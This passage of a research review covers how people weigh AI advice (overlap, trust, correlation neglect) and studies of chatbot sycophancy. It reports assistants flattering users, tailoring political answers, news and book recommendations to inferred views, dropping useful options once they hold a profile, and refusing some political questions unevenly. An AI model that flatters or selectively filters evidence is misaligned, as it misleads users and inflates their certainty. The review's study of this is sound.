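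The first error can't make up for the second, as an example shows. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is a reason for more suspicion than usual, because it is three times the base rate. But the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability, which may well be a reason for the radiologist to lower their estimate. If they treat the AI's reading as independent and apply the estimated weights, they instead raise their estimate to 67 per cent. Putting less weight on the AI would make the increase smaller, but it would still be a move in the wrong direction.

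This pattern appears in the data. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their own, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5 per cent of assessments, treating the readings as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. In those cases the AI moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. They also prove that people whose only mistake is to underweight an AI's advice can never do worse by seeing it. Underweighting alone therefore cannot explain the cases in which radiologists did worse, but treating the readings as independent predicts them.

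The researchers chose among these models after seeing the data and had not preregistered that analysis. Radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48 per cent of them improved with the AI. But the study comes close to testing whether people are more cautious about AI when its information overlaps more with their own, and it appears that they are not.

### Overlap, awareness and trust

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) turn these two errors into a general theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their example, a physician doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of key test results, and so counts those results again. The AI helps only if its new information is worth more than the distortion from counting the old information twice.

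In a follow-up paper, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe the situation with three quantities:

- *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has. It is 0 if everything the AI knows is new to the worker, and 1 if nothing is.
- *Awareness* is how much of that overlap the worker allows for, from 0 (complete correlation neglect) to 1.
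- *Trust* is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, relative to what an ideal reasoner with the same beliefs about overlap would give it.

If the worker and the AI are equally capable, an ideal worker multiplies the evidence from each by 1/(1 + overlap) before adding them. With no overlap, both count in full. With complete overlap, each counts for half, so the shared evidence counts once. This is why the user in the opening example should have stayed at 75 per cent. Whatever the overlap, a worker with no awareness counts their own evidence in full and adds the AI's evidence multiplied by their trust in it.

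#### How a better AI can make things worse

Suppose a worker gets 76 per cent of yes-or-no questions right alone, already has 90 per cent of the AI's evidence, trusts the AI fully and has no awareness of the overlap. The formulas give these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Ideal worker with the AI | Neglectful worker with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| 65% | 76.1% | 75.1% |
| 74% | 76.3% | 76.0% |

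The neglectful worker does worse as the AI improves from 56 to 65 per cent. A weak AI has only a few pieces of evidence, and the worker already has nearly all of them. Counting them twice gives them too much weight relative to the rest of what the worker knows. A somewhat better AI has more pieces to double-count, so the distortion grows. Once the AI has most of the worker's evidence, the worker counts nearly everything twice, so the relative weights are about right again and the AI's few new pieces start to help.

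These losses are small. Under full trust, the formula implies that a neglectful worker does at most about 1.4 percentage points worse with the AI than alone. But the formula covers only whether the worker picks the right answer, not how confident they are. Counting all the evidence exactly twice doesn't change a yes-or-no answer, but it raises confidence from 75 to 90 per cent. For someone deciding whether to change their diet or stop a medicine, confidence may matter as much as the answer.

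Low trust reduces the damage. With full trust, an AI can hurt a neglectful worker if the overlap is above one half, but at a trust level of 0.285, the overlap has to exceed about 0.86. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that it isn't always good to encourage people to trust an AI fully.

#### What workers did

Their estimate of how much trust people have, 0.285, comes from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker was assigned one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate uses data from the 315 workers who gave an answer and a confidence level before seeing a definite recommendation from the AI.

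The AI raised workers' accuracy from 61 to 82 per cent, even though they gave its information only a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. Workers who had GPT-4o got 85 per cent right, compared with 88 per cent for the model alone.

This comparison holds workers to a demanding ideal, however. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over up to 50 attempts. Workers didn't see these results, so they couldn't know that the AI was nearly always right about one question and inconsistent on another, and some of their caution may have been reasonable. The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It beat the workers by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but trailed them by 1.4 points with Llama. Workers could read the AI's reasoning,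 and with Llama, the weaker model, they apparently gained more from this than they lost by trusting the AI too little.

The study provides much less evidence about awareness. One method gave an estimate of 0.315, which is close to neglect, while another gave 1, which means no neglect. Kong and colleagues could reject an awareness of exactly zero but couldn't otherwise narrow it down, mainly because the overlap was so small. Their preferred estimates of overlap were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

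These figures describe models answering on their own. They leave out any overlap that arises when an assistant builds its answer on the user's opinion. That overlap could be far larger. The study therefore shows that people underweight AI information, but not how they weigh it when most of it came from them.

### Agreement and contradiction

An average discount can also hide large differences between pieces of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (short for "data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the United States to look at photographs of faces and state the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Each participant saw 160 photographs, and the study collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

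The AI was right 76 per cent of the time and the participants 62 per cent, rising to 66 per cent after the advice. In 79 per cent of cases they didn't change their answer at all. What they did in the rest depended mainly on whether the AI agreed with them:

- When the AI confirmed a belief of at least 90 per cent, the average change was 0.8 percentage points.
- When it contradicted people who were almost sure that someone was under 21, their average probability of "over 21" jumped from 2.5 to 32 per cent.
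- When it contradicted people who were almost sure that someone was over 21, the average fell from 98 to 78 per cent.
- When it contradicted people who were only slightly on the other side of 50 per cent, they moved by about 8 points.

This is partly because a person at 98 per cent has almost no room to go up. But after the AI said "More likely Over 21", people who had already put the probability anywhere above about 62 per cent didn't move detectably on average. Half of the participants knew how often the AI was right for each age group. If they had treated its advice as independent evidence, someone at 70 per cent should have gone to 87.

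By the same calculation, people moved too far when the AI contradicted them. Someone at 2.5 per cent should have moved to about 7 per cent, not 32. This reaction may have been more reasonable than it looks, since people who state extreme probabilities are often overconfident, and the AI's disagreement gave them a reason to reconsider. Still, it doesn't fit the idea that people give all AI advice a quarter of its proper weight.

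When asked at the end, participants who knew the AI's accuracy had a somewhat better idea of it than those who knew nothing about it, but both groups revised their beliefs in much the same way. This is another case in which knowing more about a source did little to change how people used it.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described average behaviour better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. Under this rule, people treat "More likely Over 21" as a statement to agree with. Someone already above 50 per cent agrees with it and doesn't change their view. Someone below 50 per cent moves part of the way towards 50 per cent, and the best estimate was slightly more than half the distance. A person who starts at 2.5 per cent would move to about 29 per cent.

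This seems like good news for people whose assistants agree with them, because agreement hardly moved anyone. An ideal reasoner would respond in much the same way to an assistant that sometimes echoes the user. Suppose an assistant repeats the user's view half the time and otherwise gives an independent opinion that is right 75 per cent of the time. Its agreement should multiply the user's odds by only 1.4, because it might be an echo, while its disagreement should divide them by 3, because it must be an independent opinion.

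But the AI in this experiment never knew what participants thought, so it couldn't have been echoing them, and they ignored agreement that deserved some weight. This habit might protect users from a bare "you're right", but we can't assume that it protects them when a chatbot gives reasons for agreeing, as chatbots usually do. A user who is 70 per cent sure that eggs are harmful learns nothing new from being told that they probably are, but three paragraphs about inflammation seem new even if they only expand on the user's own remark.

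### Why a general discount doesn't correct for overlap

The radiologists and the ChatBench workers both gave AI information about a quarter of its ideal weight. This caution alone does not correct for double counting, because the correction has to vary with how much of the AI's information the person has already counted. The person should give full weight to new information and none to repeated information.

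Return to the user at 75 per cent, and suppose they give whatever the assistant provides a quarter of its full weight. The assistant offers evidence that looks worth 3 to 1:

| What the assistant's evidence is | Correct belief | Belief with a fixed discount |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new | 90% | 80% |
| The user's own evidence in new words | 75% | 80% |

The user moves to 80 per cent in both cases, updating too little when the assistant has something to add and too much when it doesn't. Someone who looked only at the average would think the user was cautious and miss their inability to tell new information from repetition.

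The discount also becomes less effective with repetition. If the user applies it separately to each rewording, four rewordings move them from 75 to 90 per cent, the same result as counting the original evidence twice at full weight. An assistant that remembers what a user believes could easily return to that belief four times in a month.

The evidence that people's discounts are this rigid varies in quality. Hossain and Okui changed the amount of correlation directly and estimated that people took almost no account of it, but they used numerical forecasts from imaginary analysts. Agarwal and colleagues have the best evidence from AI advice, because a model in which radiologists ignore overlap fits their behaviour best. The ChatBench data are consistent with workers fully allowing for overlap, and Kovach and colleagues didn't measure it. None of these experiments ran the most direct test,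 which would give people equally accurate advice from two AIs and vary only how much of it they already knew. Having one of the AIs read the participant's opinion first would bring the test closer to how people use assistants.

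## How far deployed assistants fit their answers to the user

Commercial assistants often know what a user thinks, unlike the AI in the photograph experiment, and how much the user should discount their answers depends on how they use that knowledge. An assistant that learns a user fears eggs are harmful could keep the same facts and conclusion but word them more sympathetically. It could also choose different studies, or state a different conclusion, such as that eggs are probably harmful. Of these, choosing different studies exploits selection neglect, but researchers have mostly measured changes in the conclusion because they are easier to score.

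### How researchers measure sycophancy

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model a question, add the user's opinion, and count how often the answer changes. This "flip rate" can be misleading because models' answers vary even without the opinion, users are sometimes right, and a user's opinion can be evidence.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in one line from the user, to account for ordinary variation. It tests eleven models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label the validity of each claim in advance to account for users who are right. An AI grader sorts the replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

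Allowing for evidence is harder. If a user says that eggs give them a rash, the assistant should think an egg allergy more likely, and that shift towards the user's view is not sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two by asking a model for a probability under three conditions. In one it has only some evidence, in another it also learns that a named third party expects the outcome, and in the last the user says "I believe" instead. If the model treats an opinion purely as information, it shouldn't matter much whose opinion it is, so any extra shift for the user suggests sycophancy. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, the average shifts work out as follows:

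| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 48% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o mini's answers shift by 10 points when the user gives an opinion, but 8 of those points also appear when the opinion is somebody else's, so a simple before-and-after test would overstate sycophancy. In the small Llama model, the whole shift depends on the opinion being the user's. Comparing the user with a third party could still miss some sycophancy, because mentioning a third party's opinion may hint at what the user thinks. Users also sometimes know more than a stranger would, for example about how their own negotiation is going, which would justify some of the extra weight given to their opinions.

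Atwell and colleagues also check models against their own probabilities. They ask a model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the belief that should follow. If that belief is 67 per cent, a model that moves from 75 to 85 per cent when given the user's opinion has moved further from its own standard, while one that moves from 60 to 67 per cent has met it by accident. They found both patterns, so a sycophantic shift doesn't always make a model less accurate. However, this benchmark gives the user's opinion no weight, so it can count even a reasonable allowance for that opinion as an error.

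### Simulated partisans talk to ChatGPT and Grok

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether chatbots adapt to a user's politics when the user never states them. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political identities, from far left to far right, and three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic). These simulated users argued with Grok and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, about immigration, elections and vaccines. They repeated each combination 100 times in early 2026, when GPT-4o was already old. They measured which news sources the chatbots recommended, whether the chatbots came to agree with the user, and how much confidence they expressed about facts.

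The recommended news sources differed greatly between personas. Of Grok's recommendations for outlets that the ratings site AllSides places on the left, 60 per cent went to the far-left persona and 3 per cent to the far-right one. For outlets on the right, 2 per cent went to the far-left persona and 52 per cent to the far-right one. Of the three measures, this is the closest to selecting information, since a user who follows the recommendations will read different facts.

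According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The simulated user judged when this had happened, ending the chat with a codeword if it thought it had won the argument. Many of the positions were opinions or modest claims, such as that both parties should be able to trust elections, and agreeing with those is hardly a fault. The abstract also reports that pandering was strongest with confrontational personas, but judging by the codewords, the confrontational version of each of the five political identities won agreement less often than the sympathetic version.

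At the end of each session, the team asked factual questions in identical words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" in over 85 per cent of conversations with centrist and liberal personas, but in only about 60 to 70 per cent of those with the far-right persona. In the rest, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, which changed the emphasis but left the conclusion much the same. Written answers about the cause of global warming and the harms of vaccines hardly varied, although numerical confidence ratings varied more.

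#### How quickly and how widely the chatbots adapted

The adaptation appeared early in a conversation, and later turns added little. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar the chatbot's text was to the user's over 15 turns. Average scores lay between about 0.65 and 0.80, and similarity rose by only about 0.02. Most of the increase came from the far-right personas, whose views started furthest from the chatbot's.

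The tailoring also spread to subjects the user hadn't raised. Of ChatGPT's recommendations of books by conservative authors, 53 per cent went to the far-right persona and 2 per cent to the far-left one. The far-left persona received 39 per cent of the recommendations for health-food restaurants, about twice what an equal split among the personas would give. The audit does not establish whether any of this carries over to a separate conversation. Its supplement introduces a test of persistence but reports only the effect of discussing a topic earlier or later in the same session, which was small.

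#### Evidence from real conversations

Estimates from simulated users may be too high. Bisbee and colleagues regard theirs as a ceiling because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored the user's wording and ChatGPT's from −1 for liberal terms such as "undocumented worker" to +1 for conservative ones such as "illegal immigrant", leaving out chats in which the user had asked for a particular slant. For each one-point increase in the user's score, ChatGPT's score was 0.32 points higher on average. Across different chats by the same person, the figure was 0.42.

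This shows that assistants adapt to real people, but only in their choice of words. Someone who repeats a questioner's term may just be trying to be understood, and can give the same facts whichever term they use.

### Rules that differ by topic, product and version

A newer audit found no single rule for users to learn. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most conversations, the user revealed a view during small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and counted a reply as a refusal if it only described both sides.

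| System | Answers refused | Lowest average, by type of user | Highest average, by type of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 |

All four systems leaned towards the user's side on average, but the averages cover only the answers that took a position. Google's Gemma 4 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of those to everyone else. A conservative who gets an opinion from Claude can't tell that a liberal probably wouldn't have been given one.

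All six systems moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint about abortion. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave practically the same answer to everyone, while Grok's average fell from 9.6 out of 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus, to 6.8 for strong sceptics. All the systems condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser.

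A user who judges how agreeable an assistant is from everyday conversation could therefore be badly wrong. Someone who noticed GPT-5.5's answers shift towards their view on pizza would discount its answer on climate change too much, because it would have given a sceptic the same answer. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulations could learn a single sycophancy rate, but a real user would need to learn one for each kind of question.

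They would also have to relearn it with each new version. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 and, five months later, on Grok 4.3. Grok 3 moved towards users on both sides when it didn't refuse to answer, whereas Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. With refusals scored as neutral, the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7, so a test of average slant would have missed most of the change.

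Carry-over was rarer here than in the book and restaurant recommendations that Bisbee and colleagues studied. After the abortion questions, the user asked about access to guns, which had not come up before. Only Grok's answers changed to match the user's politics.

Timoneda scored only the systems' positions, so the audit can't show whether two users who got the same conclusion also got the same arguments for it.

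### Which options the user never sees

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured omissions directly. They took 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 invented users, and pooled all the options that the models suggested to anybody, about 20 per request. They then identified which of these would be useful to each user, and checked how many appeared in the answer that this user received. The table gives the percentage of useful options included, depending on what the model knew about the user:

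| Model | Nothing | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 | 40 | 46 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 37 | 54 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 41 | 44 | 37 |

When given a person's profile, these models left out more than half of the options that would have been useful to that person. The omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a regression in the same paper estimates the effect of a profile at only about 5.5 percentage points. Some narrowing may also be good advice, since a short list can be more helpful than a long one, but the user can't tell whether a list was shortened for convenience or to fit a stereotype.

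Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference in a user's profile, for instance from favouring A to favouring B, and 95 per cent of the responses switched sides. This is the comparison the egg user would most like to make. The researchers appear to have drawn these cases from questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the figure isn't a rate for all questions.

Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped only a little. The share of useful options that GPT-5.4 mini included rose from 39 to 45 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when it had no information about the user.

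None of these audits gives an assistant a fixed set of studies and records which ones it shows to a worried user and which to an unworried one. The nearest substitutes are audits of advice and news sources. We therefore know more about how often assistants agree with people than about how one-sided the evidence they present is, and users need to know how one-sided it is to correct for it accurately.

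### Profiles and memory

Using personal information isn't always sycophantic. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy should take it into account when suggesting recipes. *PersistBench* (2026) therefore limits its definition of memory-induced sycophancy to questions that call for a neutral, factual answer whoever is asking.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a user profile affects inappropriate agreement, using 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. Putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without a profile, rates ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent, so the choice of model mattered far more than the profile. Rates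 would be lower in ordinary use, because these messages were designed to cause trouble.

Giving the models someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests they were responding to the match between the person and the message. The effect of the user's own profile faded when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. The models also agreed most with the users who least wanted correction. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14 per cent of those that signalled a lot.

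Invented profiles are neater than the information a real assistant has about its user. Jain and colleagues studied real conversations and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, at 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. But models mirrored users' viewpoints more only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. An assistant that can't infer a user's politics may therefore flatter them without slanting the news to suit them.

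Sycophancy also depends on what a memory system keeps from an old conversation. *Recalling Too Well* found that, with a memory system called Zep, the later sycophancy rate on moral questions was 25 per cent if the assistant had originally supported the user's mistaken belief and 16 per cent if it had pushed back. When the user had admitted the error, the rate dropped sharply in every system tested. A user who changes their mind without telling the assistant gets no such benefit, because the assistant has a record of only the old view.

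Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that it fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but that what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising, increased slightly. A user who still discounts answers as much as an older model warranted may now be discounting them too much.

### What users notice

Audits can't show whether people notice that an assistant is tailoring its answers to them. Interviews and surveys suggest that people notice some of the ways assistants agree with them, but differ on whether this is a problem.

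Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people to compare manipulative and neutral replies. Participants often recognised manipulation from cues such as exaggerated agreement or slanted framing, but sometimes saw the same behaviour as ordinary help. Being able to compare replies gave them an advantage over users, who see only one version of an answer.

People may not notice that a chatbot is sycophantic even after using a less sycophantic one. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices debug machine-learning models with a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most of them failed to detect the excessive sycophancy. Novices are poorly placed to detect it because they would need to know that the idea the chatbot was praising was wrong.

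People who become sceptical of a sycophantic assistant may do so because they can check its answers. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave one group a chatbot built to be sycophantic and another group standard ChatGPT, and asked both to answer questions with known answers. The first group said they trusted their chatbot less, and were less willing to keep using it when they had the choice. On a question like the risk of eggs, users can't check the assistant against a single correct answer.

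Agreement can also raise trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang varied whether a chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted to the views of its 224 users. Agreement made the less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but had the opposite effects for the friendly one. People apparently became suspicious when a chatbot was friendly and also agreed with them.

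People can also see political slant in AI answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. But seeing a slant is different from noticing that an assistant has fitted its answers to your views, because for that you would have to know what it tells other people.

Users seem to judge an assistant mainly by its manner, which is a poor guide to what it has left out. A dry reply may still omit half the relevant studies. If developers remove the flattery but don't change how the assistant selects information, they could take away the cue that makes some users suspicious.

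## Experiments with people and agreeable chatbots

Users might be cautious about what they conclude from an assistant even if they can't tell from its manner what it has left out. Researchers have looked for signs of this caution by having people talk to chatbots that agree with them, then measuring what they believe or choose. The results conflict. In several experiments, people became more certain of their initial views, but in a large experiment covering 30 kinds of decision, they moved away from those views.

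### A puzzle where the chatbot picks the examples

Batista and Griffiths predicted that examples made to fit a user's guess would raise confidence without bringing the user closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people with their version of the 2, 4, 6 game. Each participant saw those three numbers, guessed the hidden rule and rated the guess from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then offered another sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again. The game ended after one more round. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2, 4, 6 suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers that go up by two.

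The chatbot's instructions differed between groups:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked (the default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking but could choose its own sequences. In that group 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot, so praise probably did not hold people back. It seems to have mattered more whether the sequences could prove a guess wrong. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has no reason to reconsider, whereas random even numbers will usually break the pattern at once. Sequences chosen to contradict a guess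 may have helped less than random ones because they did not rule out similar guesses. One of the paper's examples, 2, 8, 14, rules out "going up by two" but not "going up in equal steps".

The gap between the random sequences and the default chatbot is too large to be chance, although Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison. They had planned to compare the confirming and contradicting chatbots, but the difference in how many people found the rule wasn't statistically significant. They also call the default and confirming chatbots equivalent, but for finding the rule they counted any difference within about 12 percentage points as equivalent, which is a wide margin when the rates are 6 and 8 per cent.

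About 16 per cent of the random group left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. If those who left were doing badly, the random group's 29.5 per cent rate of finding the rule is too high. But even if a sixth of the group had left before the last guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still be about 25 per cent.

Participants were rating their latest guess, and the random sequences had usually just refuted an earlier one. Anyone who has seen two guesses fail should be unsure of a third, so the fall of 56.8 points should not be read as distrust of the chatbot. The increases in the other groups look small by comparison partly because their ratings had little room to rise. The random group must have started at an average of at least 56.8 to fall that far, and the others probably started about as high.

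Participants didn't know how the chatbot chose its sequences, so they had no particular reason to discount them. Their rising confidence therefore doesn't show how they would have reacted if they had known. Worryingly, people who used the default chatbot became more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong, even though it had no instructions to confirm anything.

### One-sided facts and warm words

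*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in all, on political questions about which people already have opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. It validated one group's view of gun control, questioned another group's view, and, without special instructions, discussed gun control with a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. Another 1,019 people then did much the same with GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

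People who talked to the agreeable chatbot became more extreme and certain in their views, while those who talked to the challenging one became less so. The agreeable chatbot also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. But these chatbots had been instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from standard models.

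The third experiment is the most informative about filtering because it separated supplying facts from validating people's views, which agreeable chatbots normally do together. It involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). The agreeable and challenging chatbots each had a version that supplied facts and a version that only validated or disagreed. The facts accounted for the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, and the validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation.

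This fits the photograph experiment, in which an AI's agreement alone hardly changed anyone's views. It also suggests that the flattery people complain about affects their beliefs less than the evidence that comes with it. It is harder to say whether participants were wrong to shift their views, because there is no benchmark for how much these facts should have changed their minds.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the same two factors on a less familiar topic, ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants used an AI search that returned information either for or against the policy, in either a neutral or a very sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller but significant effect. The researchers assigned the slant at random, so the information was one-sided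 but not tailored to participants' views.

In the same experiment, people who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone, as we would expect if knowing a topic reminds people of what is missing. People who think of machines as objective were more easily swayed by slanted information. Oddly, those who already trusted AI were less easily swayed, so trusting AI may be quite different from thinking it objective.

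*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI was instructed to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, in some cases for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the AI could increase it. This conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding on certainty. The topics may explain some of the difference, but nobody has run both designs side by side.

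### Who was in the right

Users also ask chatbots about quarrels, where there are fewer facts to select and more room to take sides. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed a user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments on how such endorsement affects people.

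In two of these experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

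Those who got the agreeable reply rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined situations and 1.0 points in their own. They were also less willing to make amends, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who got the critical reply.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with critical ones, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the agreeable reply making people feel more justified and how much from the critical one making them feel less so. They didn't include a neutral reply because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that users may see a chatbot as on their side if it simply doesn't object.

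Selection also plays a part here, because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Users therefore lost the consideration most likely to change their minds. Overlap is also a problem, as it was for the radiologists, because the chatbot in the live chats knew only what the participant had told it.

### Why an agreeable chatbot looks fair

Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although both had been instructed to respond to the user's opinion in a particular way. Apparently people judge a chatbot's bias largely by whether it agrees with them. If so, an assistant that filters evidence to suit them will seem fair, and they will be suspicious of one that challenges them instead.

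People also changed their minds despite their suspicion. The chatbot they rated as highly biased still made them less extreme and less certain. They might have moved further if they had trusted it, but its arguments may also have been good enough to justify the change.

Cheng and colleagues also found that people could trust a source less and still be influenced by it just as much. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, they gave participants identical replies but told some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its replies as worse, but the agreeable reply shifted their judgement of who was right by as much as it did for the others. The AI label gave them a reason to doubt the source but no sign that it was inclined to agree with them, so it didn't suggest any particular correction.

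Participants in those experiments trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one, rating its capability and integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher. They were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". The effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends were also stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

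Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of agreeableness. They told GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested a default version with no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the default version 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent. The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policies (stricter content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the four versions.

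The objective version was the best at sticking to the truth but got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, people gave it 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the default version. They also found it the least respectful. Its prompt included an instruction to stay polite, but the prompts changed tone and agreement together, so we don't know whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked its tone.

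Opinions changed in about 37 per cent of the discussions, with no significant differences between versions. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the default one, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects on belief. In a separate experiment, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written. Those with the objective version added more words (15) than those with the mildly sycophantic one (7), but the final emails were about equally good in every group.

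People liked the two sycophantic versions no better than the default one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, users rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Users seem to dislike contradiction more than they want additional agreement. The usual amount of agreement may already be as much as they want, and it may be too familiar for them to see it as a slant.

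### Advice that weakened people's leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result goes against most of this. In March 2026, they had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would double the amount sent, but it had a 10 per cent chance of being lost.

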